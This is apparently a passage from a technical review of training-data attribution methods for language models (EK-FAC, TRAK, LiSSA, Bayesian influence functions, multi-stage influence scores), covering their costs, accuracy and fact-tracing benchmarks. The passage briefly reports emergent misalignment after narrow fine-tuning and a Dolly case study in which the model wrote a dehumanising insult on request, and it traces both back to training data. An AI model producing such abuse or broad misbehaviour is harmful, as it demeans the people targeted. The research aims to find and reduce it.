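The comparison used conjugate gradient as the ground truth because retraining would have taken too much compute. Conjugate gradient solves iteratively for the damped inverse-curvature product, without a Kronecker approximation. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking and the conjugate gradient ranking, averaged over the queries. The time per query covers all 500 passages.

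| Method | Correlation | Time per query | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | reference | 913.878 s | none |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 3.574 s | 1.168 h |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.523 | 2.645 s | 1.141 h |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | 1.254 h | none |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | 5.847 s | none |
| Arnoldi | 0.071 | 235.227 s | 3.353 h |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 0.047 s | 18.633 h |

Even including the time needed to fit it, EK-FAC takes less total time than conjugate gradient from the fifth query onwards. TRAK is the fastest per query because its training gradients are already compressed and stored, but its one-time setup includes training ten more models. At these speeds, its total time would fall below EK-FAC's only after about 18,000 queries. Small differences in the time per query are probably due more to the code than to the methods, since the gradient dot product took longer than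 EK-FAC even though it skips a step.

In this comparison, Arnoldi iteration keeps only the 20 directions with the largest curvature. This may explain its poor result, because inverting the curvature matrix gives those directions the least weight.

### What these correlations measure

Conjugate gradient and EK-FAC both estimate the same damped score, with damping of 0.0001. TRAK estimates a different score, using a different output, gradients compressed to 4,096 numbers, and an average over ten models each trained on half the data. Its correlation of 0.013 means that its ranking has almost nothing in common with the damped score of one particular model. The experiment did not test whether TRAK predicts the results of retraining, so the low correlation does not show that it fails to do so.

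The reference is also only an estimate, because the team ran conjugate gradient on small batches of data. LiSSA solves the same equation but agreed with the reference less well than EK-FAC did, partly because the team stopped it too soon. In a direction with no curvature, the damped inverse should multiply the gradient by 10,000. With the team's scaling factor of 0.001, LiSSA reaches a multiplier of only about 10 after 10,000 steps, the longest run they tried.

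Leaving out the attention layers lowers the correlation from 0.612 to 0.523, a relative fall of 14.5 per cent. Bao and colleagues also give 14.5 per cent as the attention layers' share of total influence, and conclude that they contribute only this much although they hold 25 per cent of the analysed parameters. But the fall in correlation does not measure that share. If the attention part of every score equalled the MLP part, attention would contribute half of the influence, yet leaving it out would not change the ranking. Measuring the share would require adding up each layer's part of the scores. The table does show that using only the MLP layers saves about a quarter of the time per query, with some loss of accuracy.

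These scores are all single-stage and come from a model well over a thousand times smaller than dolly-v2-3b. The experiment supports using EK-FAC to approximate curvature, but it does not test how the multi-stage score combines the curvature of two models.

### TRAK and EK-FAC in retraining tests

EK-FAC also tends to outperform TRAK in tests that do retrain models, although TRAK does better in these tests than the Penn Treebank figure suggests. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed linear datamodeling scores for a small image classifier, and EK-FAC consistently did better than both TRAK and gradient similarity.

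Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on language models in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They removed the training documents each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy on factual questions fell. A larger fall means the method was better at finding documents the model depended on. With the standard scores, removing the largest set of documents reduced accuracy by 30 per cent for EK-FAC, 8 per cent for TRAK and 7 per cent for the gradient dot product.

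TRAK's result rose to 40 per cent when the team left out the correction $Q$ and used the log-odds gradients directly. The usual loss has almost no gradient at a token the model already predicts confidently, even if that token states the fact in question. Log-odds gradients do not shrink like this. EK-FAC's result also rose, to 46 per cent, when the team gave it log-odds gradients and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The multi-stage score uses the usual loss for its training documents, so it may have the same weakness.

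In another test, the model learned invented facts, so the team knew which documents each one came from. When each fact appeared in a single document, TRAK recovered about 90 per cent of the right documents and EK-FAC 70 per cent. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10 per cent and EK-FAC 45 per cent. The better method therefore depends partly on how often the training data repeat a fact.

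Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the linear datamodeling score cannot judge attribution for one specific trained model, which is what someone studying a released model usually wants. They also found that gradients from untrained models gave informative scores. Some of what attribution methods predict about retraining must therefore come from the data and the network's design, not from what a particular model has learned.

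### How much better curvature helps

In a more demanding benchmark, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and retrained it 400 times to check the scores for 50 queries. The Spearman correlations were 0.983 for MAGIC, 0.387 for SOURCE, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar, an influence method that compresses gradients.

MAGIC is an exact form of unrolling. It saves selected intermediate states of the training run and recomputes the rest, which makes it feasible for larger networks. Its predictions are almost perfect, so randomness in retraining cannot explain EK-FAC's low correlation. Most of the gap must come from what EK-FAC leaves out or approximates, including the path training took.

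Like SOURCE, MAGIC requires intermediate states of the training run. Developers often release only the final weights, and outsiders can then use these two methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves. EK-FAC can work from the final weights, provided the training data are available.

More accurate curvature approximations also improved retraining predictions in the small digit classifiers that Hong and colleagues studied, but the largest approximation errors did not always reduce attribution accuracy the most. In an eight-layer network trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), ignoring interactions between layers accounted for only 8 per cent of the total curvature error but 47 per cent of the loss in attribution accuracy. EK-FAC always ignores these interactions, which were stronger in deeper networks. This is a reason for caution when using it on a 32-layer language model, although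 the study did not include transformers.

There is also a case for leaving curvature out. A step of ordinary gradient descent on one document changes the loss on a query by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. The TracIn method adds up these changes over training. Sindlinger and colleagues use a simplified version with gradients from the final model only, and argue that it is less naive than it looks. But it does not account for how later training alters the effect of a step, and it did much worse than EK-FAC in the removal test by Yu and colleagues.

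Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2025) traced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more widely, back to the training data. Quirke and colleagues report that removing the data Jaburi's team identified reduced the behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text. This is causal evidence that attribution can find influential fine-tuning data, but it does not show whether a more accurate Hessian would have done better.

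### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues avoid inverting a curvature matrix altogether. Their method takes the trained parameters and repeatedly moves them a little, using gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. At each step it records the loss on every training document and every query. If the losses on a document and a query tend to rise and fall together, the document gets a high score. Leaving out the minus sign in their definition, the score is the covariance of the two losses:

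$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{Bayes}}(z,q)=\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma\left(L(z,\theta),L(q,\theta)\right)$$

$\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. In a direction where the total training loss has curvature $h$, the sampled parameters have variance of about $1/(h+\gamma)$. Two losses with slopes $g_z$ and $g_q$ in that direction have covariance of about $g_zg_q/(h+\gamma)$, which is the damped influence score. The covariance can also reflect higher-order structure in the loss that a Hessian misses. Unlike EK-FAC, the method applies to any layer, including the embeddings and layer normalisation that the multi-stage score omits.

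Bayesian influence functions have no factors to fit, but every sample requires computing the loss on all the documents and queries. They suit a few queries or scores for individual tokens, whereas EK-FAC can reuse its fitted factors across many queries. Kreer and colleagues compared the two methods on the Pythia models, using 400 training passages, 18 queries and 2,000 samples. For the largest models, their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory.

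That comparison measured only cost. To measure accuracy, the team retrained an image classifier with about 2 million parameters and the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million. On the image classifier, the two methods were about equally accurate, and EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the language model, EK-FAC was more accurate, which the team attributes to the difficulty of sampling a language model's parameters well. So there is no evidence yet that the faster scores are as accurate for the large language models where the speed matters most.

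### Model size and software

The claim in Bao and colleagues' abstract that existing approaches "lack scalability to billion-scale LLMs" is not true of single-stage scores, though it fits multi-stage scores better. Grosse and colleagues had already used EK-FAC on a model with 52 billion parameters, and by the end of 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues had scored pretraining data for an 8-billion-parameter model and Laura Ruis and colleagues for one with 35 billion. For multi-stage scores, the largest model in Chen and colleagues' work was about a thirtieth the size of Dolly-v2-3b.

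Open-source libraries have since made single-stage scores easier to compute. Kronfluence, released in July 2024, is the official implementation of the method Grosse and colleagues used. Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, adds MAGIC, SOURCE and a store of gradients that later queries can reuse. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that can collect gradients during an existing training run without changes to the training code. The table gives the largest model on which each library completed EK-FAC in published tests.

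| Library | Largest model | Hardware | Curvature factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | 14 billion | Eight A100 GPUs | Full size |
| Bergson | 14 billion | Eight A100 GPUs | Full size |
| dattri-LLM | 110 billion | Four H200 GPUs | Compressed |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because, for these tests, Liu and colleagues randomly projected the inputs and output gradients of each weight matrix to 64 numbers each. For the Pythia-2.8b matrix described above, this would shrink the factors from 137.6 million numbers to about 12,000. The projection makes the method feasible for very large models but discards most of the detail in the curvature.

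Other savings in dattri-LLM do not change the scores. The library can store the inputs and output gradients at each token instead of a document's full gradient for a weight matrix. For a 512-token document and the same Pythia matrix, this takes a quarter of the space. For each layer and operation, the library uses whichever form it estimates will require less computation.

Liu and colleagues also tested accuracy by repeating short training runs with single passages removed. On GPT-2, estimates from a method that follows the steps of the AdamW optimiser had a correlation of 0.845 with the actual changes in loss, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC. The researchers ran the same kind of test on models with up to 7 billion parameters, far larger than those in most retraining studies.

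None of the three libraries lists the multi-stage score as a built-in method, but Bao and colleagues have published code that fits the factors for both models and combines them.

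## Testing whether the method finds the right pretraining documents

The most direct way to test a multi-stage score is to remove a pretraining example, repeat both stages of training, and compare the actual change in the fine-tuned model's loss with the predicted change. Chen and colleagues did this with small image classifiers. Bao and colleagues, working with a language model, instead checked whether the highest-scoring sentences state the fact that answers a question. This takes far less computation, but it does not show that those sentences caused the answer.

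### Removing images and retraining

Chen and colleagues pretrained one network to tell birds from frogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and another to tell apart the digits 0 to 3 in MNIST. They fine-tuned the first on the other eight CIFAR-10 classes and the second on the other six digits. For each pretraining image they tested, they added up its scores over the whole fine-tuning test set. Then they removed the image, retrained and measured how much the loss changed. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the scores and the measured changes.

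| Images | Shared layers during fine-tuning | Curvature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen | Included | 0.62 |
| MNIST | Frozen | Included | 0.47 |
| MNIST | Frozen | Left out | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Updated | Included | 0.40 |

The last row is closest to current practice with language models, because fine-tuning changed the shared layers and the score relied on the proximity term. A correlation of 0.40 means the scores account for about 16 per cent of the variation in the real changes. The two MNIST rows are good evidence that curvature matters, at least in that network.

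These results support the two-stage formula more than they support Bao and colleagues' version of it, because Chen and colleagues computed the curvature products with conjugate gradient rather than EK-FAC. Summing scores over a whole test set may also hide errors that matter when tracing a single answer.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the scores to clean the pretraining data. Removing the 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 pretraining images scored as most harmful raised accuracy on the new task from 58.15 to 58.36 per cent, while removing a random 10 per cent lowered it to 58.08. The improvement is about 17 more correct classifications out of 8,000 test images, which could easily be chance variation between training runs.

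### The fact-tracing test

Fact tracing is the task of retrieving the training sentences that state a given fact. Bao and colleagues adapted a benchmark that Ekin Akyürek and colleagues published in 2022. Its facts come from LAMA, a test of language models' factual knowledge, and each consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "born in" and a city. LAMA's prompts are fill-in-the-blank sentences, which the team rewrote as questions, such as "Where was X born?", to suit BLOOMZ-560m.

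The sentences to retrieve come from T-REx, a dataset that matches facts of this kind with sentences from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. For each question, the methods ranked a pool made up of four groups:

- the sentences that state the fact
- the 100 best matches according to BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question
- 100 random sentences with the same answer
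- 100 other random sentences

Bao and colleagues measured success with mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and recall@10. MRR is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. If the first correct sentences for three questions rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is $(1+0.5+0.1)/3$, or about 0.53. Recall@10 measures how often correct sentences reach the top ten.

The team ran three trials of 200 questions each. They compared the multi-stage score with BM25, the single-stage score computed on BLOOMZ alone, the gradient dot product, and the similarity of the two models' internal activations. The multi-stage score did best on both measures when the damping was $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$. At $10^{-4}$, it performed about as well as the single-stage score and the gradient dot product. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval was far from perfect even in the best result.

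### Why the damping matters so much

When the damping is far larger than the curvature values, an influence score is close to the gradient dot product. The table shows how quickly this happens for two directions, one with a hundred times the curvature of the other. The score multiplies each direction's contribution by $1/(c+\lambda)$, where $c$ is the curvature in that direction and $\lambda$ is the damping.

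| Damping | Multiplier at curvature $10^{-5}$ | Multiplier at curvature $10^{-7}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 9,091 | 9,990 | 1.1 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 90,909 | 909,091 | 10 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 99,900 | 9,090,909 | 91 |

The fact that the three methods converged at $10^{-4}$ suggests that most of the relevant curvature in these models is well below $10^{-4}$.

This also complicates the comparison with the single-stage score, which applies one inverse curvature matrix while the multi-stage score applies two. If both models had the curvature values in the table, the second inverse would raise the ratio from 91 to about 8,300. The multi-stage score therefore corrects for curvature much more strongly at the same damping, and some of its advantage may come from this rather than from representing the two stages of training. Applying the fine-tuned model's inverse twice would help separate the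 two explanations, but the experiment did not include this control.

The damping is also hard to choose in practice. The team could see which value worked best because the benchmark labels the correct sentences, but someone tracing an ordinary answer has no such labels. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in proportion to each layer's average curvature, which at least adapts it to the model. The fine-tuning damping also serves as the proximity constant $\alpha$, so lowering it to $10^{-8}$ amounts to assuming that fine-tuning erased most of pretraining's effect wherever the curvature is much above $10^{-8}$.

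### What the benchmark leaves open

The pool puts BM25 at a disadvantage because it always contains BM25's 100 best matches, including the wrong documents that BM25 ranks highest. The wrong documents that an influence score would rank highest may not be in the pool. BM25 should therefore perform about as well on the whole collection, while the influence scores would probably do worse.

The drop can be very large. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested TRAK on facts from T-REx. TRAK's MRR was 0.401 when each fact came with 300 wrong sentences, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. BM25 scored 0.592 on the full search. TRAK's score fell largely because of the type of gradient it uses and its lack of normalisation, so the multi-stage score might not fall as far. Still, beating BM25 in a pool of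 about 300 sentences is weak evidence that a method would beat it across a corpus.

The sentences also only stand in for the pretraining text. Bao and colleagues found that BLOOM's English Wikipedia data covered 96.81 per cent of the benchmark's 2,288 possible answers and 77.94 per cent of its 31,180 entities. But an article about a city may not mention everyone born there, so this coverage does not show that the model saw each fact in training.

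BLOOMZ's top three predictions also included the right answer for only 45.85 per cent of the questions. For the rest, the methods had to find sources for an answer to which the model gave a low probability, so a failure might reflect gaps in what the model had learned more than an error in the score.

Before fine-tuning, the figure was 5.08 per cent. But when the team gave both models real T-REx sentences with the answer missing, they scored almost the same, with 25.48 per cent accuracy for BLOOM and 26.27 for BLOOMZ. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to answer questions and that most of the facts came from pretraining, which is the situation the multi-stage score is meant for.

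### Stating a fact and causing an answer

A sentence that states a fact may not be the reason a model gets that fact right. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, which concerns how data shaped a model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support an output. Fact tracing rewards a method for finding supporting sources, whereas influence functions estimate how the data shaped the model's behaviour.

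Chang and colleagues measured both on an 8-billion-parameter model, using 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, corrects its compressed gradients for curvature and scales them to the same length. To measure contribution, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table shows the results for the full T-REx collection, with the last column averaged over each method's top ten sentences.

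| Sentences chosen by | MRR | Recall@10 | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx labels (sentences that state the fact) | – | – | 0.52% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.41% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.35% |

BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the fact, but the sentences TrackStar found had more effect on the model, even more than the sentences with the correct label. The same pattern appeared in a search of all 365 million passages of the model's pretraining data.

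The last column somewhat favours gradient methods, because they calculate something close to the effect of a single training step. It also measures what a sentence adds to the finished model, which may already have learned the fact from similar sentences, so it does not directly measure what happened in pretraining.

Many of TrackStar's top passages matched only part of the fact. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the Ethiopian capital from the name alone. Influential passages stated the fact more often as models became larger and trained for longer, but a large gap remained in the 8-billion-parameter model.

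Normalising the gradients to the same length raised the MRR of the gradient dot product on T-REx from 0.064 to 0.266. Without normalisation, long and irrelevant passages often ranked highest in the search of the pretraining data, because they tend to have large gradients. The multi-stage score does not normalise, which probably matters less for single sentences, as in the fact-tracing test, than for whole articles.

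### Retraining without the facts

Sindlinger and colleagues went further and retrained language models from scratch without the relevant text. For each fact a model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one entity was rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned only that entity. They did this for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and one trained on Wikipedia.

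The first model had learned roughly 113 of the facts it had a fair chance to learn, and it lost 52 of them. The Wikipedia model lost 261 of roughly 660. Each model kept more than half of these facts even though nearly all the sentences that could have stated them had been removed. Some sentences probably escaped the filter because they used another name for an entity, and a model could sometimes find the answer by elimination because the test was multiple choice. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that sentences stating a fact are the "right" documents for an attribution method to find.

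For the facts the models lost, the team knew that the removed sentences had mattered. They then tested whether influence scores could pick these sentences out from a sample of five million others. To isolate the fact, they ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct answer than a wrong one. At best, 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities for the first model, and 26 per cent did for the Wikipedia model. These rates are far above chance, but most of the top sentences did not mention both entities. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 per cent mentioned only one.

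K-FAC was the most consistent method. It did best on all four grammatical patterns the team tested, while TrackStar was slightly better on facts. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction raised average precision on the grammatical patterns only from 55.9 to 56.1 per cent, and the team did not try it on facts. All of these scores were single-stage, so the experiment does not test the multi-stage score. The same design could test it, but that would require fine-tuning both the full model and the one trained without the target sentences.

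### The Dolly case studies

Bao and colleagues also applied the multi-stage score to dolly-v2-3b, the largest model they tested. They asked it where fortune cookies originated, and it answered China. Of the Wikipedia articles in the candidate set, the one on fortune cookies scored highest. According to that article, fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and most likely came from cookies made by Japanese immigrants to the United States.

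The article is on topic but contradicts the answer. It might have contributed to the mistake, because it repeatedly mentions fortune cookies alongside Chinese restaurants and Chinese food. We can't tell from the score alone whether it did. Bao and colleagues suggest that users could read the top documents to check whether an answer has a reliable basis. That would have worked here, but an ordinary search for "fortune cookies" would have found the same article.

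The example is even less informative because every candidate on the shortlist already resembled the query, so nearly any ranking would have put something relevant at the top. It would be more useful to show how the multi-stage score reordered the shortlist and whether the new order was better. The damping may also have mattered, since Bao and colleagues give $10^{-4}$ as the fine-tuning damping for their later experiments, and in the BLOOMZ test this value made the score behave much like a gradient dot product.

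In the other case study, the team asked Dolly to write a hostile comment about an ethnic group, and it produced a dehumanising insult. The top passage from the pretraining data was a joking, dictionary-style entry that stereotyped the same group in milder terms but did not contain the insult. Because the prompt asked for abuse, the output partly reflects the model's tendency to follow instructions.

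Removing the passage and retraining would show whether it mattered, but the effect of a single document would probably be very small. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Common function words and isolated odd tokens had distorted the document scores. When the researchers corrected for these and penalised specific toxic passages during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The scores were therefore informative, but removing whole documents was too coarse a way to use them.

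### A similar score on larger models

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the large-scale method most similar to the multi-stage score. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They computed query gradients on the fine-tuned models, and document gradients and EK-FAC factors on the pretrained ones. They treated the fine-tuning curvature as the same in every direction, which gives the same ranking as the multi-stage score with a very large $\alpha$.

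The researchers scored 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data, without first narrowing them to a shortlist. The answers to factual questions appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. The sample covered only part of the pretraining data and may not have contained every answer, so these figures are not rates of successful retrieval. The larger model was also asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. The answers often appeared in documents in other languages, including Spanish and Portuguese.

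The team used only fine-tuning data to check whether its scores reflected causal effects. When it removed the most influential fine-tuning documents and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell more than when it removed random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity.

On mathematical questions, the top documents almost never contained the answer, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The models seemed to draw more on examples of the method. For all 20 questions that asked for the slope of a line between two points, the larger model's top 100 included documents that explained the calculation or implemented it in code. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, a kind of page that a similarity shortlist can miss.
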